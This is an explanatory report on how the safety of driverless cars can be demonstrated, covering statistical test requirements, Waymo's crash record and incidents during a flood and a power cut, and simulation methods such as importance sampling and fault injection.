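The conservative method becomes much more demanding once people have died. To claim a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, an assessor would need 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion under the classical calculation. This is because, under the prior that is now least favourable, a car that had reached its goal would cause only one death per million billion miles, so each death is strong evidence that the car has not reached it. The researchers chose that rate as a lower limit to allow for disasters such as a tyre failing on the highway. The result depends heavily on this limit, which is worrying for a safety decision because nobody can measure it. If the limit were 1,000 times higher, the same formula would give about 45 billion miles.

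### When the assumptions fail

A statistical bound can still hold when there are unforeseen conditions. If an unknown hazard occurs as often in testing as it will in use, the failure count already accounts for it. The bound fails when the hazard is missing from the test, occurs in clusters or first appears after testing.

A reliability claim can weaken when a machine is used in different conditions from those it was tested in. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but only 1% of those miles are in snow. It then moves to a city where 10% of the driving is in snow. In the worst case, all the remaining danger is in snow, and the upper limit on the death rate becomes ten times as high. In general, the limit can be multiplied by as much as the largest ratio of a condition's share of use to its share of the test. If the test included no snow, it sets no limit on the danger from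 snow.

Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that the mix of inputs must be identical in testing and in later use, not just similar. They describe a program whose developers assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Testing only with good reception would have missed this dependence, no matter how many hours it ran. No road test can match future driving exactly, so in practice assessors have to ask how large the mismatch might be.

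**The limit assumes a constant failure rate.** A test of new cars without failures sets a limit only for new cars. If wear or new kinds of traffic later double the failure rate, the limit doubles too. Butler and Finelli point out that if the rate changes with time, engineers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing. A one-year test also can't reveal problems with parts that start to fail in the sixth year, however many cars the company drives.

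**Independent trials.** Suppose that once every ten years, on average, an unusual event such as a freak storm causes 50 crashes across a fleet in one day. The long-run average is five crashes a year. If crashes were independent, a fleet with that average would have a crash-free year less than 1% of the time, so one such year would be strong evidence that the average was lower. But because the crashes happen together, about 90% of years have none. After a crash-free year, the zero-failure rule would give an upper limit of three crashes a year, which is below the true average of five. Adding more cars in the same city doesn't help, because the same storm would affect them all. To rule out an event this frequent with 95% confidence, the company would need about 30 years without one, or tests in many places with separate weather.

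Researchers can build some dependence into the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference with a separate probability that one failure directly follows another. The assessor also states how likely the test runs are to depend on one another. The method could account for a car that makes the same mistake several times in a row, but the assessor still has to judge how much dependence is plausible.

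**Unchanged software.** Under Littlewood's cautious rule, the count goes back to zero after an update. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old record a company can keep. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, which would take the 100-car fleet about ten months. At 80% confidence, B needs about 170 million, more than A did, because the assessor had 90% confidence in A's design but knows only that B is probably no worse than A. The same figures apply if the software stays the same and the car moves to a new city.

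**Undetected failures.** Ladkin and Littlewood stress that the rule also requires engineers to detect every failure. If engineers notice only one failure in six, the true limit is about six times as high as the one they calculate. Silent data corruption is much easier to miss than a death.

Safety drivers also make failures harder to count. A driver may take over unnecessarily, or may not notice a dangerous moment that ends safely by luck. Zhao and colleagues add that as a car improves, its driver may trust it more and pay less attention. Fewer disengagements could therefore mean a better car, a less alert driver, or both.

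### Modest targets are within reach

Most of the impossible numbers above come from very strict targets. For a warehouse robot, a company might be satisfied to show that dangerous failures happen less than once per 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or about two months for 200 robots running continuously.

Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about machines on farms and industrial sites. If the target is one failure per 1,000 miles, the classical method needs about 3,000 failure-free miles. With 90% prior confidence that the machine is ten times better than the target, the conservative method needs fewer than 1,000.

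Systems that act only occasionally are also easier to test. A nuclear reactor's protection system has to respond to rare emergencies, so engineers can simulate thousands of them in far less time than they would take to occur. According to Littlewood, engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that the system will fail in at most one of every 1,000 emergencies, and about 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers ran the larger number of tests for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. But the tests didn't represent real emergencies in the right proportions, so they couldn't support the claim directly. Experts considered them alongside other evidence and accepted a claim of one failure per 1,000 emergencies instead of the original one per 10,000.

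An emergency braking system might suit this approach, since it acts rarely and each test is short. A car's ordinary driving software doesn't, because it makes many decisions every second and engineers can't test it on the road much faster than it normally runs. Simulation can be faster, and importance sampling can correct for testing rare dangers more often than they occur, but the simulated dangers have to resemble the real ones.

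For driverless cars, the crash rate is probably the most practical modest target. Bishop (2016) argued in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from killing anyone. About a million miles without a crash, such as 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, would then be enough to show that a car crashes no more often than human drivers do.

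Even a good car is unlikely to drive a million miles without a crash. Google's test cars had 11 crashes, most of them minor, in about 1.3 million miles up to 2015. A company would therefore have to compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers, and detecting a 20% improvement takes tens of millions of miles. A large fleet can feasibly drive that far. But fewer crashes might not mean fewer deaths, because a driverless car could avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed that a human driver wouldn't.

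Companies can also start with a modest claim and strengthen it as their cars drive more miles safely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one such approach, called "confidence bootstrapping". The company first deploys its cars in limited stages to contain the risk while evidence is scarce, although the earliest passengers and other road users are still exposed when the evidence is weakest. At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower limit on the chance of operating for a set future period without a failure, and more safe driving raises that limit.

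## What have driverless taxis shown in service?

One fleet of driverless taxis, Waymo's, has driven far enough to give a useful estimate of its crash rate. By the end of June 2026, it had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, whereas people driving the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. The fleet has also blocked streets during a power cut and driven into floodwater, and crash figures capture little of either problem.

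### Waymo's crash record

US companies have had to report driverless crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, since 2021. Waymo compares its own reports with human crash rates on a public website. The figures to June 2026 count every crash, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
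|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, and show the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced each count. A fleet that averages anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three. Even at 8.8, the cars would have 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

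The results to the end of March, three months earlier, were similar. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes over 220.6 million miles. There had already been three serious crashes by then, so the next 50.7 million miles added none. Those miles alone put the 95% upper limit at about 0.06 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate. This limit is useful because it reflects only recent software, but it is provisional because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether a crash was serious and marks a case "unknown" until it obtains one.

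The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Those 88 made up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

### Where the human figures come from

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because some streets are much more dangerous than others. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

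Police don't hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.47 (1 ÷ 0.68) to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, each has had a crash, so Waymo counts both vehicles in the human figures. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet's crashed vehicles per million miles with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

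### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Driverless car companies reported even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They said yes or maybe for 22% of them, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver.

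Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, Waymo's rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had only two crashes there.

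The San Francisco result depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. The IIHS researchers calculated a human rate of about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles there, roughly a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. They included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets its cars use. They also did not correct for unreported injuries.

The comparison least favourable to Waymo that the two sources allow is between its own injury rate of 0.67, which includes minor and alleged injuries, and the IIHS figure of about 1.5 for human drivers across all four cities. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. There seems to be a benefit whichever benchmark is used, though its size varies.

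The study still relies on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. Zipper (2026) argues in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't yet know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* counters that companies must report every serious incident and that anyone can download the data. It adds that journalists at *Understanding AI* regularly check how Waymo classifies its crashes and have occasionally found errors. Outsiders can't check the mileage as easily, but Waymo would have to be overstating it more than fivefold to explain the whole difference in injury crashes.

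### Empty cars, new cars and rear-end crashes

A driverless taxi often has nobody in it, so a crash can injure fewer people. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect across several companies. Someone was injured in 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars and 28% of the driverless ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the gap shrank to 22 points, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the original gap.

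That percentage doesn't apply to the whole reduction in injury crashes, because the cars also crash less often. Airbag deployments are a useful check because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with deployments fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Having fewer people in danger is also a benefit, although it could disappear if empty taxis add enough traffic.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard for comparison. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, points out that the human figures include drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. Old cars don't seem to explain much of Waymo's advantage. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88%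 lower than for all human-driven cars and 86% lower than for the newest ones. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest. The insurer Swiss Re worked on the study with Waymo. The exact percentages are uncertain because Waymo had only 11 claims in total.

Drunk driving is harder to remove from the comparison, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. The data therefore show that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on average, but not that they crash less often than a sober, attentive driver.

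There is little sign that the cars cause other people to crash, for example by braking so suddenly that the driver behind hits them. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 crashes in which another car hit a Waymo from behind and two in which a Waymo hit the car ahead. Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers, although with so few crashes the 95% interval just includes no difference.

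### How many deaths would human drivers have caused?

Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test without deaths would require, but it doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

The number of deaths to expect depends on which human rate is used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, that comes to three or four fatal crashes, each with at least one death. In Waymo's four cities, the IIHS data show that human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes. The local rate is higher partly because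 it counts every vehicle in a crash, which is also how Waymo counts its own.

Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths and contains three crashes, so at most three crashes were fatal. If all three were, the fleet's record on deaths would be roughly what the national rate predicts. If none were, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a 5% chance of avoiding fatal crashes by luck at the national rate and about a 0.3% chance at the local one. Waymo hasn't reported the number of fatal crashes separately, so the 271.3 million miles could be strong evidence of fewer deaths or hardly any evidence at all.

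When Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated that it would need about 300 million miles without a death, which would take around 20 years. In spring 2026, the fleet covered 50.7 million miles in three months. At that pace, 300 million miles takes about 18 months. Koopman's other concern still applies, which is that the calculation assumes software updates never introduce a new defect.

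### What the record leaves out

The benefit is well established for injury crashes on the city streets where Waymo operates. It may not extend to other roads, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a fair comparison. The cars have improved most on human drivers at pedestrian crossings and ordinary intersections, which freeways don't have, and freeway crashes happen at higher speeds.

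The record also includes almost no driving in snow, because the cities it covers get very little. About 89% of the miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest from Austin and Atlanta. San Antonio, where one of the flood incidents took place, isn't included.

Waymo's results don't show how safe other companies' driverless cars are. According to the summary in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, a former competitor, that a person might have reported to police, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate.

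Waymo's record combines many versions of its software. Jang's insurance paper treats each release as a sudden change in risk, unlike the gradual changes in a population of human drivers. Pooling the versions makes sense for measuring what the fleet has done so far, but it gives less assurance about a new release, especially one with defects that affect rare situations.

### Averages and single incidents

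Koopman objects to judging robotaxi safety by net statistics. Koopman thinks people will compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, and expects it to be years before the overall numbers at scale are known. Past events support the prediction about public reaction. Teoh and colleagues note that one incident was enough to shut down Uber's programme, after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and one was enough to shut down Cruise's, after a taxi dragged a pedestrian.

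An average injury rate isn't enough to judge safety, because it leaves out dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* describes school bus violations in Atlanta that began with the school year in September 2025. They continued after a supposed fix in November and a recall on December 10, with another violation on January 12, 2026. The recall notice explains that a car could yield to a bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

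Koopman is right that a low crash rate doesn't excuse a known defect. However, judging the cars only by their incidents would ignore that Waymo's cars had roughly 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The crash rate is the better guide to whether replacing human drivers has reduced harm so far. Individual incidents are more useful for finding what to fix, and for spotting a danger before it has injured enough people to affect the crash rate.

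### Floods

On April 20, 2026, a Waymo driverless taxi in San Antonio slowed for floodwater on the road and then drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and placed interim limits on their operation. Its fleet had just over 2,500 cars the previous December, so the recall probably covered most or all of them. A recall that broad is consistent with a systematic fault, which every copy of the software shares.

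On November 18, nearly seven months after San Antonio, Waymo cars stalled during flooding in San Francisco, and the company paused its service there.

Flooding is a foreseeable hazard, and the software in San Antonio recognised it, since it slowed the car down, but its response was wrong. Slowing down is sensible on a wet road, where the main danger is skidding, but it does little to help in deep water. At any speed, a 2.2-tonne car that is 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide starts to float when the water rises about 25 centimetres above its floor, assuming that little leaks in. The tyres lose grip before then.

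It would be better for the car to stop before the water or take another route, but it has to estimate the depth from the surface, and a shallow puddle can look like a flooded dip. Taxis that stopped for every puddle would be useless in ordinary rain, so engineers have to choose a threshold and accept that the cars will sometimes stop for shallow water and sometimes drive into deep water.

This makes the failure different from Koopman's kangaroo example, in which the software made a mistake about an animal its makers hadn't considered. Adding "floodwater" to a list of dangerous conditions wouldn't have fixed the response. By November, flooding was clearly a known hazard for Waymo's cars. The San Francisco stalls show that the cars still had trouble with it after the recall, though they don't prove that the cars repeated the San Antonio mistake.

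### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* describes videos of several driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to the company statement in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a "confirmation check" before proceeding. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But the power cut caused a surge in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers, leaving cars waiting in already congested streets.

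A staff check that works well when one car requests it can leave hundreds of cars stopped when they all request it at once. As an invented example, suppose 20 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. If the fleet normally sends 10 a minute, the queue is rarely long. If a power cut raises that to 100, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after five minutes 300 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes, even if the staff answer in order and make no mistakes.

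Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Waymo set up the process by which its cars request human checks during early deployment, when its fleet was smaller, and was adapting it to its current scale. The company also began updating its cars with specific information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for human checks, but the cars will have to handle some dark intersections well enough without one.

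Fortune (2025) reports concern that the stopped cars could obstruct firefighters and police officers responding to emergencies. On the San Francisco radio station KQED, the presenter Alexis Madrigal said the incident had exposed two weaknesses in the city, its old electrical infrastructure and its new fleet of driverless cars. The electrical failure disabled part of the fleet just when the city needed clear roads.

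### When one cause stops many cars

The power cut was a common-cause failure that affected a whole fleet without anything having to break inside any of the cars. Each car had its own sensors, computer and brakes, but they all depended on the same software and the same group of people for guidance.

The average time that cars spend stuck doesn't show whether they get stuck together. For example, each car in two fleets of 1,000 taxis might be stuck 1% of the time. In the first fleet, cars get stuck independently, so about 10 are stuck at any moment and almost never more than 25. In the second, all 1,000 get stuck together for a total of about 88 hours a year. Only the second fleet can block a whole city. If those 88 hours coincide with storms and power cuts, the blockages will also come when emergency crews are busiest.

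Crash figures don't capture most of this harm. Waymo's crash record would include a collision between another vehicle and a stopped taxi, but not a fire engine that arrives late because taxis are blocking the street. To measure the risk, a city would also need to know how many cars had stopped at the same time, where, and for how long.

It would also need to watch this as the fleet grows. Ten cars waiting for help across a city are a minor nuisance, but a thousand may overwhelm the staff and block streets. The safety engineers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings both told reporters that robotaxi companies should face additional permit requirements once their fleets become large. That seems justified, because a good record with a few hundred cars is weak evidence of what happens when several thousand need help at once.

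Making a car more cautious doesn't necessarily make the road safer. Stopping may be the safest choice for one car that can't handle a situation, but the San Francisco cars created a new hazard by stopping in traffic. Designers of safe stops therefore have to consider what happens when many cars stop at once.

### What a pause leaves untested

Pausing a taxi service during a flood is usually the right decision, because it keeps passengers out of danger and removes cars that might stall and block the road. But it also means the operator collects little or no evidence about how its cars behave in floods.

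Under the zero-failure rule, a company would need about 300 mistake-free encounters with flooded roads to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars respond wrongly no more than 1% of the time. A fleet that always suspends service before the streets flood will never collect those encounters in service, even if it drives another 271 million miles. Its clean record supports a claim about the conditions in which it operates and a separate claim that it reliably stops operating in all others. Events in San Francisco suggest that the second claim also needs testing, because cars stalled there on the day Waymo paused the service.

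Pauses in service can also bias the comparison with human drivers. If people keep driving through a storm while the taxis stay parked, only the human crash rate includes the storm's crashes. The effect on the present record is probably small, because only about 5% of human crashes in the IIHS data happened on wet roads, far too few to explain an 82% reduction in injury crashes. It could be much larger in a city with long, snowy winters, where a company might suspend service for days at a time.

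Waymo could test whether its cars stop at the edge of deep water, without endangering the public, by sending empty ones towards flooded sections of a closed test track. But a track can reproduce only a few of the ways a real street floods.

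## Can simulation find the rare dangerous cases sooner?

Engineers can simulate a flooded street thousands of times without endangering anyone, and they can make other rare dangers just as common in the simulator. If they do this carefully, they can cut the number of tests needed to measure a crash rate by a factor of a thousand or more. But the resulting rate covers only the dangers that can arise from what they put into the simulator.

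### Importance sampling

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and a driverless car crashes in 2% of those encounters and never otherwise. Its crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.02, or two per million trips. If cut-ins are as rare in simulation as on real roads, engineers would see about one crash per 500,000 simulated trips.

Importance sampling makes rare crashes appear sooner in simulation. Engineers raise the chance of a sharp cut-in from 0.0001 to 0.5, then weight each crash to correct for the change. The weight is the true probability of what happened divided by its probability in the simulator, so a crash involving a sharp cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002.

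| | Realistic traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sharp cut-in | 1 in 10,000 trips | 1 in 2 trips |
| Trips simulated | 50 million | 10,000 |
| Sharp cut-ins | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated crashes per million trips | 2 | 2 |

Both simulations give the same answer with about the same precision, but the altered one needs only 10,000 trips instead of 50 million. For n simulated trips, the general formula is:

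crash rate ≈ (1 ÷ n) × sum of [C(x) × P(x) ÷ q(x)]

Here x is everything the surrounding traffic does on a trip, and C(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. P(x) is the true probability of x, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator.

If the engineers forgot the weights, they would report a crash on 1% of trips, which is 5,000 times the true rate. A wrong value of P(x) is harder to notice. If they believe that sharp cut-ins happen on one trip in 100,000 when the real figure is one in 10,000, every weight is ten times too small, and so is the estimated crash rate. Simulating more trips makes this estimate look more precise without correcting it.

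The estimate can also mislead when every weight is right. Suppose a truck runs a red light and hits the car once in a million trips, which raises the true rate from two to three crashes per million trips. If the engineers make only cut-ins more common, there is a 99% chance that none of their 10,000 trips will include the truck, and the estimate will stay near two. If the truck turns up on a trip without a cut-in, that one crash has a weight of about 2 and pushes the estimate to around 200 per million. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased because it is right on average over many repetitions, even though almost every repetition would give a figure that is too low.

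### Training traffic to be dangerous

Real traffic involves thousands of decisions by many drivers, and the weight of a trip is the product of the weights of the decisions that engineers altered. These products can vary enormously, since a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to almost 14,000 and a hundred factors of 0.9 to about 0.00003. A few trips with huge weights then dominate the result.

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by altering only the most dangerous vehicle's decisions at a few critical moments. Every other decision keeps its natural probability and so has a weight of exactly 1. This works because most crashes involve few vehicles. The researchers cite 2018 US figures in which crashes of one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries.

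Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control when the traffic around an autonomous vehicle should become dangerous (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Each simulated vehicle in that traffic chooses among 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side and 31 levels of acceleration or braking), with probabilities taken from recorded human driving. When a crash is possible in the next second or so, the software picks the most dangerous vehicle, and the network sets the chance that this vehicle makes a dangerous move.

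The network learns by trial and error. Its score falls whenever a crash has a large weight, so it learns to make crash-causing manoeuvres more common. Most driving is uneventful and offers little to learn from. In a simpler task, where the network had to cause as many crashes as possible, training on all the data failed, but training succeeded once the researchers discarded the 99.3% of time steps in which nothing critical happened.

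They tested the method on a simulated two-lane highway, with each test covering 400 metres. The car crashed in 0.32% of tests in the altered traffic, about 20,000 times its rate in realistic traffic. After weighting, the two rates matched. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 tests in the altered traffic and 190 million in the realistic traffic.

The researchers checked the weighted rate by running 234 million tests in realistic traffic. Those tests would have included only about 37 crashes, so they can confirm the rate to within about a third. One alternative way of training the network caused more and more crashes as training went on but led to an estimate below the true rate, so a simulation can produce many crashes and still miss some of the ones that matter.

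### The University of Michigan's assessment

In October 2026, a team that includes several of the same researchers published *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested Autoware.Universe, a complete open-source system for driverless cars, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track.

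Their Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving licence test. It covers 14 skills, such as following another car and turning left across traffic, in 783 cases. The researchers left out trivial cases and those where a collision was unavoidable, then ran each remaining case three times. The car failed a skill if it collided even once.

Autoware passed six skills and failed eight. When a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79% of runs, although its normal speed there was only about 11 miles per hour. Just 7 collisions in 273 runs were enough for it to fail left turns across traffic. It was too cautious in some of the skills it passed. For example, it overreacted in most cases where another vehicle cut in.

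A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Autoware had no collisions in the 36 cut-in cases, but by the zero-failure rule it could still crash in about 8% of such cases. The researchers aim for 95% confidence by also assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they count fewer cases as similar when the case is hard. The companion paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, sets out this assumption.

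The Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated track among vehicles that occasionally made dangerous moves. Its estimated crash rate was one every 332 miles, compared with one every 333,000 miles for human drivers. The simulated rate includes collisions at under 5 miles per hour, which people often don't report, but doubling the human rate to allow for this would still leave a 500-fold difference.

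The laps also revealed a fault that the researchers hadn't known to look for. At a small roundabout, another vehicle edged slightly into Autoware's path as it entered. Autoware planned a new path around it, hit an internal error and stayed stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other, so a car could pass one test case and fail a nearly identical one, which is a problem for the assumption behind the Behavioral Competency Test. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

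One weakness that the laps exposed was already listed in Autoware's manual. The software sometimes stopped at a green light because it predicted that a vehicle on the crossing road would run a red light.

### How well does the simulator match real crashes?

The researchers' simulated human traffic had 2.93 × 10^(−6) crashes per mile under ordinary conditions, about 2% below the rate in Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types was also close to the real one in Ann Arbor.

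This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the simulator was partly tuned to produce it. Liu and colleagues explain that recordings of normal driving contain too few dangerous events to reproduce real crash rates. They therefore gave each simulated driver a small chance of failing to notice a nearby vehicle for a while, then adjusted the chances of different human errors until the simulated crashes resembled the real ones. A harder test would be to tune the simulator on one city's crashes and predict another's. Even then, people might drive differently around a driverless car that brakes or stops in unexpected places.

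The assessment covers driving at up to 30 miles per hour, by day, in sunny or cloudy weather. The researchers also bypassed the perception software and gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around the car. The crash rate therefore leaves out crashes caused by misread signs, fog or people the car fails to detect. It also leaves out crashes caused by hardware faults, because the method assumes the car is free of errors. Autoware would probably crash more often if all of these were included.

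On the physical track, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software did use its own sensors. It passed all ten cases, five with a dummy car turning left and five with a dummy child crossing the road. With ten passes, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and the researchers present these runs only as a demonstration that the method works with real cars.

### Searching for a fault at the worst moment

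Engineers can also search for hardware faults and dangerous traffic together, since a fault that is harmless on an empty road can be deadly behind a braking truck.

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, an early tool for finding dangerous faults sooner in simulation. DriveFI first records a simulated drive without faults. For each moment of the drive, a statistical model then predicts how the car would move if one value in its software, such as the throttle command, were wrong. If the free distance around the car was greater than its stopping distance before the fault but wouldn't be afterwards, DriveFI marks the fault as critical and runs it in the full simulator.

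In one example, a car was accelerating on a highway at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle moved into its lane, cutting the first car's margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car could no longer stop in time.

Simulating all 98,400 possible faults in one drive would have taken 615 days. DriveFI picked out 561 critical faults across three drives in under four hours, and 460 of them caused a collision or another hazard when simulated. The paper's reported 3,690-fold speed-up leaves out the 54 hours that the simulations took. With those included, and using the paper's figure of 615 days, the speed-up is about 250-fold.

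For comparison, the researchers ran 5,000 random injections over several weeks and found no hazards. This comparison overstates the benefit of a guided search because the two methods injected different kinds of faults. DriveFI set software values to extremes, such as full throttle or a missing obstacle, whereas the random faults included single bit flips in a graphics chip, most of which never changed the car's commands. The researchers also injected the bit flips into Nvidia's driving system but the guided faults into Baidu's. The 460 harmful faults were about 0.16% of all the extreme faults possible in the three drives. If the 5,000 random faults had come from that same list, about eight should have caused hazards.

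In a 2026 study of OpenPilot, Zhao and colleagues took the idea further by searching for both the worst bits to flip and the worst moment for the fault to begin. They ranked the network's weights by their influence on the planned path, then flipped individual bits in the top 100 to see which changed the path most. They used simple rules for the timing. For example, a fault that made the car accelerate began when the car was close behind another vehicle and gaining on it.

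When the bits were chosen, choosing the moment as well increased the share of runs in which the car got dangerously close from 31% to 42%. Collisions with the vehicle ahead rose only from 21.5% to 24.5%. When the bits were random, timing made no difference, and the car got too close in 0.5% of runs either way. The choice of bits therefore mattered far more than the choice of moment. One reason may be that a flipped weight stays wrong for the rest of the run, so the car is likely to reach a dangerous moment anyway. The comparison understates the effect of timing, because the "random" moments all came from a part of the drive when the car was already driving fast and close to the vehicle ahead.

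The effect of a sensor fault also depends on the driving situation. In the tests that *FaultGene* uses as its reference, a driving system whose camera lost 10% of its frames completed 94% of runs when following another vehicle, but only 55% when overtaking. FaultGene uses a language model to write such tests, which run on real driving computers connected to a simulator. *FaultGene* estimates that this cuts the preparation for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. A campaign of 1,000 runs would still take 203 hours, down from 440, because the runs themselves are no faster. An engineer also has to specify each fault in advance.

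Guided searches find weaknesses for engineers to fix, but they don't give a failure rate because they deliberately pick unusual faults and moments. Importance sampling could turn the results into a rate, but engineers would need to know how often each fault really occurs, and the data on silent errors in chips are too poor for that.

The searches also depend on what their models include. DriveFI's model of the car's motion leaves out skidding, road conditions and weather. A throttle fault that leaves enough room to stop on a dry road could cause a crash on ice, but DriveFI would reject it as harmless.

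### What the simulator leaves out

Nobody had to think of the roundabout fault in advance, because it came from a combination of things already in the simulator: a roundabout, two vehicles and an unlucky gap between them. Simulation is very good at finding unexpected combinations like this, and computers can work through far more of them than experts in a workshop can.

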